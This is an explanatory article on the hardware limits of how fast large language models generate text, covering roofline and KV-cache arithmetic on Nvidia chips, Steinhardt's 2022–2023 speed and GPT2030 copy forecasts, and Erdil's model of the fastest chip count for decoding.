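# Limits on how fast large language models can generate text, and what they imply for forecasts of AI serving capacity

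## What limits how fast a language model writes

A large language model (LLM) writes text one token at a time. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, according to *KV Cache Sizing*, documentation from the data-storage company MinIO. Each new token requires arithmetic, reads from memory and, if the model occupies more than one chip, messages between chips. The hardware sets a minimum time for each of these, so a given model on given hardware has a maximum speed, which anyone can estimate from the model's size and the chip's data sheet.

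The maximum speed matters for people waiting for an answer and for AI agents that may write hundreds of thousands of tokens in one task. Total output matters too, because a company with a fixed stock of chips can produce only so many tokens per second across all its users. Since 2022, forecasters have used that total to estimate how many AI systems a developer, or the world, could run at once and how fast they would work.

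### How a transformer produces text

Almost all current LLMs are transformers, which *LLM Inference Unveiled* (Yuan, Shang and colleagues, 2024) describes as stacks of layers, each with an attention module and a feed-forward network. Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers and represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers. Each layer multiplies this list by large matrices and passes the result to the next layer. The entries of these matrices are the model's parameters, or weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every user request. After the last layer, the program computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token according to those probabilities, and appends it to the text. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

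A language model produces an answer in two stages. In prefill, it runs all the prompt's tokens through its layers together, since they are available from the start. In decoding, it generates the answer, and each forward pass needs the token that the previous pass produced. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024), a programmer's essay on these limits, concludes that generating a single sequence leaves no room for parallel work. Speculative decoding loosens this restriction somewhat by having a fast predictor draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass.

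Language models process a prompt much faster than they write a response. *How fast can an LLM go?* calculates that a 70-billion-parameter model running on two Nvidia H100 chips with 64 simultaneous users needs at least 37 milliseconds to process a prompt of 1,024 tokens and at least 13 seconds to write 1,024 tokens.

Attention is the part of a layer that connects a token to the text before it. For every token, each layer computes two sets of numbers, the keys and the values, which all later tokens use. The program stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for the whole text at every step. The cache's size per token is 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives this formula for 16-bit numbers. Llama 3 70B has 8 KV heads per layer with a head size of 128, so at one byte per number each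 token occupies about 164 kilobytes. A context of 4,096 tokens (the prompt plus the answer so far) then fills 0.67 gigabytes, and a context of 131,072 tokens fills 21 gigabytes. The chip must read the entire cache for each new token.

### What one decoding step costs

Most later estimates are based on the accounting that Pope, Douglas and colleagues at Google set out for very large models in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022).

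Arithmetic is the simplest limit. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N counts only these active ones. Operators usually process many requests together in one forward pass, and the arithmetic grows in proportion to the number of requests, called the batch size. Attention adds some operations, but these are few in a large model, so Pope and colleagues leave them out.

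The second limit is memory. On a typical AI chip, the weights sit in HBM, a large stacked memory beside the processor, because the fast memory on the processor itself (SRAM) holds only tens of megabytes. Each forward pass must read the weights from HBM once, however many requests share the pass, along with the KV cache of each request. A mixture-of-experts model reads only its active experts when it serves one request, but different requests use different experts, so a large batch needs nearly all of them.

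Communication comes in when several chips share the model and have to combine their partial results. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a limit study from NVIDIA Research, put the items together in a form that covers nearly every estimate of this kind:

$$\text{step time} \;\geq\; \max\left(\frac{2Nb}{C},\ \frac{W + bK}{M}\right) + t_{\text{comm}}$$

Here b is the batch size, C the chips' combined operations per second, W the size of the weights in bytes, K the size of one request's KV cache, M the combined memory bandwidth (bytes read per second), and t_comm the time spent on communication that cannot overlap with other work. The formula takes the larger of arithmetic time and memory time, rather than their sum, because a chip can fetch the next weights while it multiplies the current ones. In the blackboard lecture *The math behind how LLMs are trained and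 served*, Pope (2026) uses the same expression without the communication term. He stresses that the true time is at least this long, since the formula omits things.

This comparison of arithmetic with memory traffic is called a roofline analysis. It relies on the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it reads. Yuan and colleagues calculated this ratio for Llama 2 7B, a smaller Meta model, on an Nvidia A6000 chip with a 2,048-token prompt. In prefill, the large matrix multiplications perform more than 1,000 operations per byte, enough to use the chip's full 155 trillion operations per second. In decoding, the same matrices yield about one operation per byte, which limits the chip to 0.77 trillion operations per second, half a percent of its peak.

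### One chip

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, has 70 gigabytes of weights. A single H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, so reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds. User speed, the number of tokens per second that one request receives, therefore cannot exceed about 48. The chip performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so the 140 billion operations needed for each token take only 0.07 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for more than 99% of the step.

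Operators batch requests to use that idle capacity. A second request needs another 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic but no second reading of the weights, so it adds almost no time. The same is true of each further request until arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. The batch size at which this happens is called the critical batch size. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) derives it as pC/2M, where p is the number of bytes per parameter. For the H100 at 8 bits, it is about 300.

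The critical batch size doesn't depend on the number of parameters, because a larger model takes proportionally longer both to read and to compute with. Precision makes little difference either, because going from 16 bits to 8 lets an H100 both read parameters and perform operations twice as fast. In his lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Pope puts the figure near 300 for most GPUs and says it has stayed fairly stable over three generations of Nvidia chips. For a mixture-of-experts model, he multiplies it by the ratio of total to active parameters, since the chip must read all the parameters but computes with only a few for each token. For a DeepSeek model with a ratio of 8, he gets two to three thousand requests. The parameter counts he quotes for DeepSeek-V3, 37 billion active out of about 700 billion, would give a ratio of 19 and a critical batch size nearer 5,700.

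This calculation leaves out the KV cache. At 4,096 tokens of context, reading one request's cache adds 0.2 milliseconds to the 21 milliseconds for the weights, which is negligible for a single request but not for a large batch. Requests in a batch share the weights, but each has its own cache (unless several begin with the same long passage). Each added request therefore brings 0.2 milliseconds of memory reads and only 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic, so arithmetic does not become the limit at any batch size. For this model and chip, the two times are equal at a context of roughly 1,400 tokens. Below that length a critical batch size still exists, but it is larger than 300, and at 1,000 tokens it is close to 1,000 requests.

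Patel and Singh make the general claim that attention during decoding stays limited by memory regardless of batch size. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) supports this with measurements on small models. Throughput levelled off at the largest batches because attention had used up the memory bandwidth.

This model also cannot reach the critical batch size on one H100 because the chip has too little memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and the weights leave 10 gigabytes free, which is enough for 14 requests at 4,096 tokens each. A batch of 300 would need 200 gigabytes for its caches alone.

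### Eight chips

Operators therefore spread a model over several chips. In tensor parallelism, one of the most common methods, every chip holds a slice of every weight matrix. Together, eight H100s read 26.8 terabytes per second, so they read the 70 gigabytes in 2.6 milliseconds. If communication between the chips took no time, the limit for one user would rise eightfold to 383 tokens per second.

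Communication between chips also takes time. Under tensor parallelism, each chip computes only part of each result, and the chips must add up their parts before the next computation can begin. This exchange is a collective operation called an all-reduce. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), a simulator of LLM hardware, counts two all-reduces per layer, one after attention and one after the feed-forward network. Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, would need 160 for every token, one after another.

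These exchanges carry little data. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) gives a size of 128 kilobytes per exchange for a 70-billion-parameter model and a batch of 8. Most of the time goes to the fixed delay of starting the exchange and synchronizing the chips. The software described in *Every Microsecond Matters* (2026) cut that delay from 11.0 to 2.37 microseconds for small messages between four of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. In a step with 160 exchanges and 2.6 milliseconds of memory reads, this would reduce the time the exchanges add from 1.8 milliseconds to 0.4.

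Erdil assumes a finer division of the matrices, with four exchanges per layer. In his approximation, the delay grows with the number of chips. For eight chips it is about 3.7 microseconds per exchange, or 1.2 milliseconds per token, which lies between the two figures derived from the GB200 measurements. With this delay, and ignoring the KV cache, a step takes 3.8 milliseconds, so one user can receive at most about 264 tokens per second, five and a half times the rate on one chip. Communication takes up 31% of the step. This is at least in a realistic range, since *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that communication can account for 30–40% of decoding time in practice.

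### User speed and system throughput

Besides the speed of each request, an operator cares about system throughput, the tokens per second that a group of chips produces for all requests together. System throughput equals the batch size divided by the step time, while user speed is one divided by the step time. The table applies the formula to eight H100s serving the 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, with 4,096 tokens of context per request and Erdil's communication delay.

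| Batch size | Minimum step time | Maximum user speed (tokens/s) | Maximum system throughput (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 ms | 263 | 263 |
| 8 | 4.0 ms | 251 | 2,000 |
| 64 | 5.4 ms | 186 | 11,900 |
| 300 | 11.3 ms | 89 | 26,600 |
| 800 | 23.8 ms | 42 | 33,600 |

Increasing the batch from one request to 64 multiplies throughput by 45 and reduces each user's speed by less than a third. A further increase to 800 multiplies throughput by less than three and leaves each user with under a quarter of the speed they had at 64. The early gains come from sharing the weights across requests. By the end of the table, the chips spend most of their time on caches, which requests don't share, and throughput approaches a ceiling of about 40,000 tokens per second. The lower rows also somewhat overstate performance, because larger batches send more data in each exchange and the calculation counts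 only the fixed delay.

Davies and colleagues find a similar range of speeds for the same model on eight chips with slightly faster memory and much faster communication between chips. A single user could receive 486 tokens per second. With as many requests as the memory can hold, each user would receive 43 tokens per second, and the eight chips would produce 48,000 in total.

The table ends at 800 requests because they nearly fill the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight H100s. Pope derives a rule of thumb from this limit: a step should last no longer than a chip needs to read its full memory once, because in a longer step it would only read the same data twice. That time is capacity divided by bandwidth, which is 24 milliseconds for the H100 and about 15 for Nvidia's Rubin generation. He compares the schedule to a train that leaves every 20 milliseconds whether or not it is full. A request that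 just misses one train waits for the next, so queueing adds little delay as long as there are free places.

The trade-off affects prices. In the interview, Patel asks why some coding services charge six times as much for output that arrives 2.5 times as fast, and Pope says the main cause is batch size. A provider that promises high speed has to run small batches, so fewer customers share the cost of each pass over the weights.

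### Why a bound is not a prediction

The limit of 48 tokens per second applies to a dense 70-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter and run on one H100 with ordinary decoding, not to every model of that size. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights shrink to 35 gigabytes and the limit doubles. A mixture-of-experts model of the same total size reads less data per token when it serves a single user. Speculative decoding can produce several tokens from one forward pass, and chips that keep the weights in SRAM are not limited by HBM bandwidth.

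*llm throughput upper bounds* points out that ignoring a constraint can only make an upper bound looser, so under fixed conditions the bound stays valid. Including a doubtful figure, however, can make it invalid. The time to read 70 gigabytes at a chip's rated bandwidth is a firm minimum, but the delay of an all-reduce depends on software that engineers keep improving, so a limit that includes today's delay may later be exceeded. Erdil also notes that his formula ignores the possibility that a chip could load some of the next weights into its on-chip memory while it waits for an exchange. The figure of 383 tokens per second for eight chips is therefore a strict bound, while 264 is an estimate of what good software might approach.

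Real systems fall short of these limits by very different amounts. *LLM inference speed of light* describes a program written to get close to the limit, which reached about 90% of it with a 7-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card and about 75% with a mixture-of-experts model on an H100. *How fast can an LLM go?* compares the limits it calculates with public benchmarks of complete serving systems and finds that most configurations reach 20–50% of those limits.

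Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured single-request decoding on four Nvidia chips and found that chips with faster memory fell further short of the speed their bandwidth allows. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a short context, the L4 reached 81% of this limit and the H100 only 27%. The H100 has eleven times the L4's bandwidth but wrote only about four times as fast. Chen attributes the shortfall to the time the host computer needs to launch each small operation on the chip, and tested this by recording the whole sequence of operations once and replaying it. The H100 became 1.26 times as fast, while the L4 hardly changed. This supports the explanation but leaves much of the shortfall unexplained, because the H100 still reached only about a third of its limit. Chen also used general-purpose software, so the 27% figure reflects that software more than the chip.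 Even so, a forecast that scales the speed each user sees with the chip's listed bandwidth will tend to be too high unless the software also improves, because fixed overheads take up a larger share of each step as memory gets faster.

### From a bound to a forecast

Forecasters can use the same arithmetic to estimate serving capacity, the number of tokens per second that a stock of chips can deliver. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s, arranged in 12,500 groups of eight, all serving the model in the table. At a batch size of 64 per group, the chips produce at most 149 million tokens per second, shared among 800,000 requests at 186 tokens per second each. At a batch size of 800, they produce at most 420 million tokens per second, 2.8 times as many, shared among 10 million requests, 12.5 times as many, at 42 tokens per second each. An estimate of serving capacity is therefore only meaningful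 for a stated model, context length and minimum user speed.

The word "copy" can mean two things here. Engineers call one running copy of the weights an instance, and in this example each instance uses eight chips and serves up to 800 requests at once. When forecasters speak of a million copies of an AI working simultaneously, they usually mean a million requests in progress, each representing one worker. The developer above has 12,500 copies in the first sense and up to 10 million in the second.

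The same calculation can estimate how much hardware a given amount of traffic requires. Pope multiplies a batch of 2,000 by 64 steps per second to get 128,000 tokens per second for one system, in his example a rack of Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100. He recalls announcements that put the worldwide traffic of Google's Gemini models in the hundreds of millions of tokens per second, roughly a thousand times as much. Serving that traffic would take at least a thousand such racks, and more if they run well below the limit, as the benchmark results suggest.

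The last step, from tokens to work done, depends least on hardware. A task that requires a million tokens in strict sequence takes about an hour and a half at 186 tokens per second, and more than six and a half hours at 42. Whether 10 million slow workers accomplish more than 800,000 fast ones depends on how many tokens a task takes and whether it can be split into parts that run in parallel, and a forecaster can't get either from a chip's data sheet.

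## Steinhardt's 2022 speed limit and his forecast for 2030

The example of eight H100s assumed a fixed number of chips. With more chips, each one holds less of the model and finishes its share sooner, so the maximum speed of an AI system depends on how many chips can usefully share the work. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to find that limit in a 2022 essay, *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* He defined speed by the time one forward pass takes, regardless of how many run in parallel. When a reader asked why anyone would want this number, he replied that if future AI systems do research and development, it matters how quickly the research happens.

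The minimum time for a pass depends on how much hardware capacity an operator is willing to waste. Steinhardt therefore asked how quickly a pass can finish if every chip must reach at least 40% utilisation, meaning 40% of its peak arithmetic speed, and how much faster it can finish if the operator accepts lower utilisation.

Steinhardt assumed that operators split the work by cutting matrices into tiles, and that the operations that take most of the time can keep the arithmetic units busy once the batch is large enough. He also assumed that only a chip's arithmetic speed, its memory bandwidth and its machine's network connection limit its performance. This leaves out on-chip caches, links between chips in one machine and the routing of traffic across a cluster. The true time would be shorter than his estimate if there were a better way to split the work, and longer if he overlooked a bottleneck.

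The assumption about batching was already partly false in 2022, as Steinhardt acknowledged, because each request has its own KV cache. This mattered little at the time because, by his count, the matrix multiplications took 6 to 12 times as much work as attention for a context of 2,048 tokens and a model width of 8,192 to 16,384. But that ratio falls as the context grows, and by the same count attention starts to take more work than the matrix multiplications somewhere between 12,000 and 25,000 tokens.

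### Splitting a matrix across chips

A forward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications that have to run one after another. Take one multiplication by a matrix with d rows and d columns, and cut the matrix into square blocks with m rows and m columns. Each chip keeps one block in its memory, so (d/m)² chips share the matrix. For every request in a batch of b, a chip receives m numbers, multiplies them by its block and passes m numbers on. At two bytes per number, each chip has to handle:

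- 4mb bytes of network traffic, for the numbers coming in and going out
- 4mb + 2m² bytes of memory traffic, for the same numbers and the block itself
- 2m²b arithmetic operations

Let C, M and B now stand for a single chip's operations per second, memory bandwidth and network bandwidth. The time for one multiplication is then

$$\max\left(\frac{4mb}{B},\ \frac{4mb+2m^2}{M},\ \frac{2m^2b}{C}\right)$$

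The earlier estimate for eight chips counted the weights but not the inputs and outputs of each multiplication, which are small compared with the weights in a large block but matter in a small one. Halving m cuts the weights and the arithmetic to a quarter but the inputs and outputs only to a half, so with enough splitting a chip spends its time moving data.

To keep the arithmetic units fully busy, neither memory nor network may take longer than the arithmetic. The memory condition is 2/m + 1/b ≤ M/C, and the network condition is m ≥ 2C/B. The arithmetic takes time 2m²b/C, so the operator wants m²b to be as small as these conditions allow. If the network is fast enough to ignore, the minimum is at m = b = 3C/M, which gives a time of 54C²/M³.

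A slow network forces larger blocks. The block side is then 2C/B, the smallest batch that satisfies the memory condition is C/(M − B), and the time becomes 8C²/(B²(M − B)). Most machines contain several chips behind one network connection, and Steinhardt treated traffic inside the machine as free. If G chips hold neighboring blocks in a square grid, they can share inputs and outputs, so each chip effectively gets 1/√G of the machine's bandwidth, where a naive division would give it 1/G. With B now standing for the whole machine's network bandwidth, the full result is

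$$T=\begin{cases}\dfrac{54\,C^2}{M^3} & \text{if } B>\tfrac{2}{3}M\sqrt{G}\\[2ex]\dfrac{8\,C^2G}{B^2\,(M-B/\sqrt{G})} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Neither line includes the model's width, d, because a wider matrix is split into more blocks that go to more chips, all working at the same time. Extra layers add time because each multiplication can't start until the one before it finishes. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, Steinhardt later counted 576 A100 chips in 72 machines, with each chip holding a 1,024 by 1,024 block. He expected this arrangement to run about 30 times as fast as a single eight-chip machine, rather than 72 times as fast, because of overhead.

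### From the A100 to the B200

Steinhardt's worked example used Nvidia's A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations and read 2 terabytes from memory per second. He assumed machines of eight chips with a network connection of 2 terabytes per second, which he described as high-end. The memory formula gives 0.7 microseconds per multiplication and the network formula gives 1.2, so the network sets the limit. At a realistic 40% utilisation, the 1.2 microseconds become 3, and a link latency of about 1.5 brings the total to 4.5 microseconds. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, needs 160 multiplications in a row, two for each layer. A forward pass therefore takes about 0.7 milliseconds, which gives one user roughly 1,400 tokens per second. For comparison, Steinhardt put human reading speed at about 250 milliseconds per word.

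Repeating the memory formula for newer chips requires some care with data sheets. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100, but that figure applies only to matrices in which half the entries are zeros in a regular pattern. For ordinary matrices, it is half as large. *NVIDIA B200*, a data page from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 2,250 trillion operations per second on ordinary matrices and 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's preliminary figures for Rubin are 4,000 trillion operations and 22 terabytes per second.

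| Chip | C/M (operations per byte) | Block side and batch size | Time per multiplication | 160 multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 156 | 468 | 0.66 µs | 105 µs |
| H100 | 295 | 886 | 1.41 µs | 225 µs |
| B200 | 281 | 844 | 0.53 µs | 85 µs |
| Rubin | 182 | 545 | 0.08 µs | 13 µs |

The H100 does worse than its predecessor because Nvidia tripled the arithmetic speed but raised memory bandwidth by only two thirds. In 2023 Steinhardt concluded from a similar table that the speed available through splitting had tended to fall from one generation to the next. But he had entered an arithmetic speed of 2,000 trillion operations per second for the H100, which makes the chip look about four times slower than the figure for ordinary matrices does. He had also entered a memory bandwidth slightly below the 3.35 terabytes per second on the data sheet. With both numbers corrected, the H100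 roughly matches the first version of the A100, and the two generations after the H100 are clearly faster.

Nobody will reach the times in the last two rows. The fastest exchange between Nvidia's GB200 chips mentioned earlier took 2.37 microseconds, several times longer than a whole multiplication at the memory limit, so on recent chips other delays limit speed more than the constraint in the formula does.

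The network is an even bigger problem. For eight B200s, memory sets the limit only if the machine's network connection exceeds 15 terabytes per second, and NVIDIA lists 0.8. At 0.8 terabytes per second, the network formula gives 66 microseconds per multiplication and 10.5 milliseconds for 160 of them, or 95 tokens per second. The formula also requires blocks almost 16,000 numbers on a side, while Llama 3 70B is only 8,192 wide. Width doesn't matter only when a matrix contains more numbers than one block. The matrices here are smaller than that, so there would be nothing left to divide between machines. An operator who insists on full utilisation gets more speed by using the links inside a machine, which are 18 times as fast in total, and by connecting more chips with such links.

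*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that an A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication, because of cache delays and the overhead of starting each operation, and at least about 100 microseconds for one that uses the chip well. In 100 microseconds, an A100 at its peak could multiply two matrices with sides of about 2,500, far larger than the 468 in the table. With 200 multiplications per token, the essay calculates 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second. Steinhardt's 4.5 microseconds thus equals the minimum for any multiplication, and his 0.7 milliseconds would probably require much lower utilisation than the 40% he wanted.

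One of his readers also objected that transformers spend most of their time moving data between HBM and the processor. Steinhardt replied that this mainly affects small operations such as normalization, which made up about 40% of running time in the case under discussion. He expected such losses to limit utilisation to about 40%, not 10%. This estimate is reasonable for the batches of several hundred requests in his derivation, but not for small batches.

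### Paying for speed with utilisation

If an operator makes both the block side and the batch k times smaller, the arithmetic on each chip falls by a factor of k³, but memory and network traffic fall only by a factor of k². Traffic now takes longer than arithmetic, so the multiplication finishes k² times sooner and the arithmetic units work 1/k of the time. With k = 2, a token takes a quarter of the time, but each request occupies eight times as many chips while it runs, so the cost per token doubles.

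Steinhardt also used this favourable trade-off to answer the problem with attention. He argued that if reading KV caches keeps utilisation down to 10% anyway, the operator can choose k = 10 and run 100 times as fast.

Steinhardt deliberately left link latency out of the rule, noting that it would become the main limit once a multiplication took 1 to 2 microseconds. His A100 example is already close to that point. With k = 5, the 3 microseconds of work shrink to 0.12, but the 1.5 microseconds of latency remain, so a multiplication becomes 2.8 times as fast instead of the 25 times predicted by the rule. Latency also grows with the number of chips used, which Erdil identifies as the main reason the k² rule fails.

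Prices offer a rough check on the rule, which implies that output arriving 2.5 times as fast should cost about 1.6 times as much to produce. The coding services discussed in Pope's lecture charge six times as much. Part of the gap may be profit, since Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026) write in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* that premium-priced fast modes may bring higher margins. The comparison therefore can't establish how much the speed costs the provider.

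### How fast GPT2030 would think

Steinhardt used the k² rule again in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), which forecasts the abilities, speed and number of copies of GPT2030, a hypothetical large model in 2030. His median forecast was that it would work at 5 times human speed, and the middle half of his probability distribution ran from 0.5 to 20 times.

Human speed here means 380 words per minute, the measured rate at which people think in clipped inner speech. People read and listen at similar speeds, about 300 and 400 words per minute respectively. At four tokens for every three words, 380 words per minute is 500 tokens per minute, or 8.3 per second. But the same research put inner speech at about 4,200 words per minute once the fragments are expanded into full sentences, and by that standard GPT2030 would think at half human speed.

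In April 2023, Lev McKinney timed OpenAI's models by asking them to count upward and fitting a line to the time taken. GPT-4 produced 493 tokens per minute and GPT-3.5-turbo produced 1,641. Steinhardt used judgment rather than a formula to get from these speeds to his forecast of 5. Larger models would slow generation and better chips and software would speed it up, but after more than ten hours with the data he was "very uncertain" how the two would balance. He settled on 5 partly because he expected little practical benefit from going beyond that.

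Five times human speed is 42 tokens per second. A commenter later cited tracking data in which a GPT-4 version from November 2023 ran at about 50 tokens per second shortly after release, then slowed to 20. OpenAI's service had therefore passed the median forecast for 2030 within half a year of the forecast, at least for a while.

Steinhardt's figure of 125 times human speed applies the k² rule with k = 5, which gives 25 times the speed at 5 times the price per operation. At 125 times human speed, a model would generate about 1,040 tokens per second, or one in just under a millisecond. With 160 multiplications per token, each multiplication would have 6 microseconds, which is more than the latency of a fast exchange. The speed therefore looks possible for a model of Chinchilla's depth, but the price depends on a rule that, in his own example, fails well before k reaches 5.

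### The 1.8 million years of work

Steinhardt used the amount of computation in training to estimate how many copies of a model could be run, since whoever trains a model has the chips to run many copies of it. He divided the operations used in training by the operations needed to generate one token. For GPT-3, that is 3.1 × 10²³ divided by 3.5 × 10¹¹, or about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. At 500 tokens per minute, day and night, that is about 3,400 years of thinking.

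For 2030 he assumed a training run of 10²⁸ operations, 33,000 times as many as GPT-3's. This is midway on a logarithmic scale between an extrapolation of past growth and an estimate from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, which describes how to divide training compute between a larger model and more data, the best model size grows with the square root of training compute. The ratio of training compute to the compute needed to run the model therefore also grows with the square root, about 180-fold, which raises the 3,400 years to 620,000. By the same law, GPT-3 was four times too large for its training compute, and correcting for that raises the figure to 2.5 million years.

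He then allowed for a shortage of training text. If high-quality text were a hard limit, the ratio would grow only 8-fold. If developers generated new data at extra cost, it might grow 300-fold. He chose 100-fold as his central value and published an estimate of 1.8 million years, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million. The steps he lists multiply to about 1.4 million, but the difference is small compared with that range.

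The forecast goes on to say that GPT2030 could do this work in 2.4 months, since it runs at 5 times human speed. This doesn't follow. Making each copy faster does not give the developer more operations per second. Elsewhere in the forecast Steinhardt assumes that the training run lasts up to 1.2 years, which gives enough chips for 1.5 million copies at human speed, or 300,000 at 5 times human speed. Either way the work takes 1.2 years. To finish in 2.4 months, the developer would need six times as many chips or would have to have trained the model in 2.4 months. (Steinhardt did think an organization could increase its copies tenfold by acquiring more computing power.)

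Tom Davidson, who had built a model of AI takeoff, found a similar mistake in the faster scenario. The original text had 360,000 copies working at 125 times human speed, each doing a year's work in three days. A commenter passed on Davidson's point that this assumed extra computing power from nowhere, and Steinhardt corrected it. When speed rises 25-fold and throughput falls to a fifth, the number of copies must fall by a factor of 125, from 1.8 million to 14,400.

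In *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, rosehadshar (2024) had already taken the figures, including the 2.4 months, as given. She calculated that about 40 million people working ordinary hours would be needed to do the same work in that time, more than all the world's software engineers. Over 1.2 years, it would take about 6.6 million people. Both numbers are large partly because a copy works 8,760 hours a year and a person about 2,000.

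Hardware figures can also test the assumption that chips perform as many operations per second when decoding as when training. When the eight H100s in the earlier table give each user 42 tokens per second, they use at most 30% of their peak arithmetic speed. Complete serving systems usually reach 20–50% of such limits, or 6–15% of peak speed. If the training run reached 40% of peak, the same chips would deliver roughly 270,000 to 675,000 years of work instead of 1.8 million. These figures are for one model at a context of 4,096 tokens, and longer contexts would lower them.

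The result is sensitive to the size of training runs in 2030, which is still a guess. Steinhardt compared his estimate with one by Holden Karnofsky, who had calculated that the computing power used to train a human-level model could run 100 million copies of it for a year, assuming training took 10³⁰ operations. By Steinhardt's method, a hundred times more training gives only ten times more work, or 18 million years of it.

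Steinhardt had estimated that a million copies sharing what they learn could gain 2,500 years of human-equivalent learning in a day. A commenter objected that these years aren't comparable to human ones, because people look for gaps in their knowledge and follow a subject for years, while a model that learns from users' questions does neither. Another reader thought GPT2030's abilities would arrive sooner than forecast, because models from around 2027 would already speed up AI research. Steinhardt preferred to think of the model as a "sped-up worker" with unusual strengths and weaknesses. He guessed that it could work for several human-equivalent days before it needed a reset or outside feedback, so at 5 times human speed, someone would have to check on each copy every several hours.

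## Erdil's 2025 model of decoding on H100 chips

Under the k² rule in Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass?*, an operator can make a model four times as fast for twice the price per token, and can then repeat the trade. Many customers would accept that trade, especially those who run AI agents. Yet in 2024 the leading providers on Nvidia chips served Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, at about 56 tokens per second. Ege Erdil, who built a more detailed model of decoding for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, treated this low speed as a puzzle.

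Erdil attributes the limit on decoding speed to the delay in every exchange between chips, which grows as the operator adds chips. His earlier essay, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, put more weight on the minimum time a single matrix multiplication takes.

### The fastest number of chips

Erdil begins with a toy model that includes only the time to read the weights and the fixed delay of exchanges between chips. It leaves out the KV cache and the amount of data the chips send each other. It applies to batches small enough that arithmetic takes no longer than reading the weights.

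If n chips share a model, each reads 1/n of the weights. The chips form a square grid with √n chips on a side, and each holds one block of every matrix. After a multiplication, only the chips in one row or one column need to add up their partial results. Passing the results from neighbor to neighbor takes √n − 1 hops, and sending the sum back takes as many again. With W for the size of the weights in bytes, M for one chip's memory bandwidth, E for the number of exchanges per token and τ for the delay of one hop, the time per token is

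$$t(n) = \frac{W}{nM} + 2E\tau\left(\sqrt{n}-1\right)$$

The first term shrinks as the operator adds chips and the second grows, so there is a fastest number of chips even for an operator with unlimited money. Setting the derivative to zero gives this optimal instance size and the time per token that goes with it:

$$n^* = \left(\frac{W}{M E\tau}\right)^{2/3},\qquad t^* = 3\,(E\tau)^{2/3}\left(\frac{W}{M}\right)^{1/3} - 2E\tau$$

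Llama 3 70B has 70.6 billion parameters, which take up 141 gigabytes at 16 bits each. At the 3.3 terabytes per second that Erdil assumes for an H100, one chip would need 42.8 milliseconds to read them. The model has 80 layers with four exchanges each, so E is 320, and with a hop of one microsecond, Eτ is 0.32 milliseconds. The ratio of the two times is 134, and raising it to the power of two thirds gives 26 chips.

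| Chips | Reading weights | Exchange delay | Maximum user speed (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 153 |
| 16 | 2.7 ms | 1.9 ms | 218 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
| 64 | 0.7 ms | 4.5 ms | 194 |
| 256 | 0.2 ms | 9.6 ms | 102 |

The model generates text fastest on 26 chips, at about one and a half times its speed on 8. With 256 chips, it is slower than with 8. Using 16 chips gives 93% of the maximum speed, so an operator who cares at all about cost would use well under 26. Storing the weights at 8 bits lowers the optimum to about 16 chips and raises the maximum speed to roughly 307 tokens per second.

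Without its small last term, the formula for t* implies that speed grows with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth makes a model 26% faster. Halving the hop delay makes it 59% faster. Erdil checked the cube-root relationship against Groq, a company whose chips keep the weights in SRAM and read up to 80 terabytes per second, 24 times as much as an H100. The cube root of 24 is 2.9, and in 2024 Groq's service was generally two to three times as fast as the fastest provider using Nvidia chips. The check is loose because Groq's chips have so little memory that the company has to divide models differently.

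### Why speed falls with the square root of model size

Under the same approximation, the minimum time per token is proportional to the number of layers to the power of two thirds, times the parameter count to the power of one third. Each additional layer increases this time in two ways, by adding weights and by adding exchanges. A deep, narrow model is therefore slower than a shallow, wide one with the same number of parameters.

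Larger models usually have more layers as well as wider ones. In the Chinchilla family of dense models, the number of layers grows roughly with the fourth root of the parameter count. Substituting this gives an exponent of 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 = 1/2, so the minimum time per token grows with the square root of the parameter count, and a model with four times as many parameters runs half as fast.

Erdil tested the square-root rule on data from Pope and colleagues, who had timed PaLM, a family of Google models, on up to 256 of Google's TPU v4 chips. He gives the best times as 4 milliseconds per token for the model with 8 billion parameters, 13 for the one with 62 billion and 32 for the one with 540 billion. Starting from 4 milliseconds, the rule predicts 11 and 33 for the two larger models. The fit over the whole range is very good, although the time grows somewhat faster than predicted between the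 first two models and somewhat slower between the last two.

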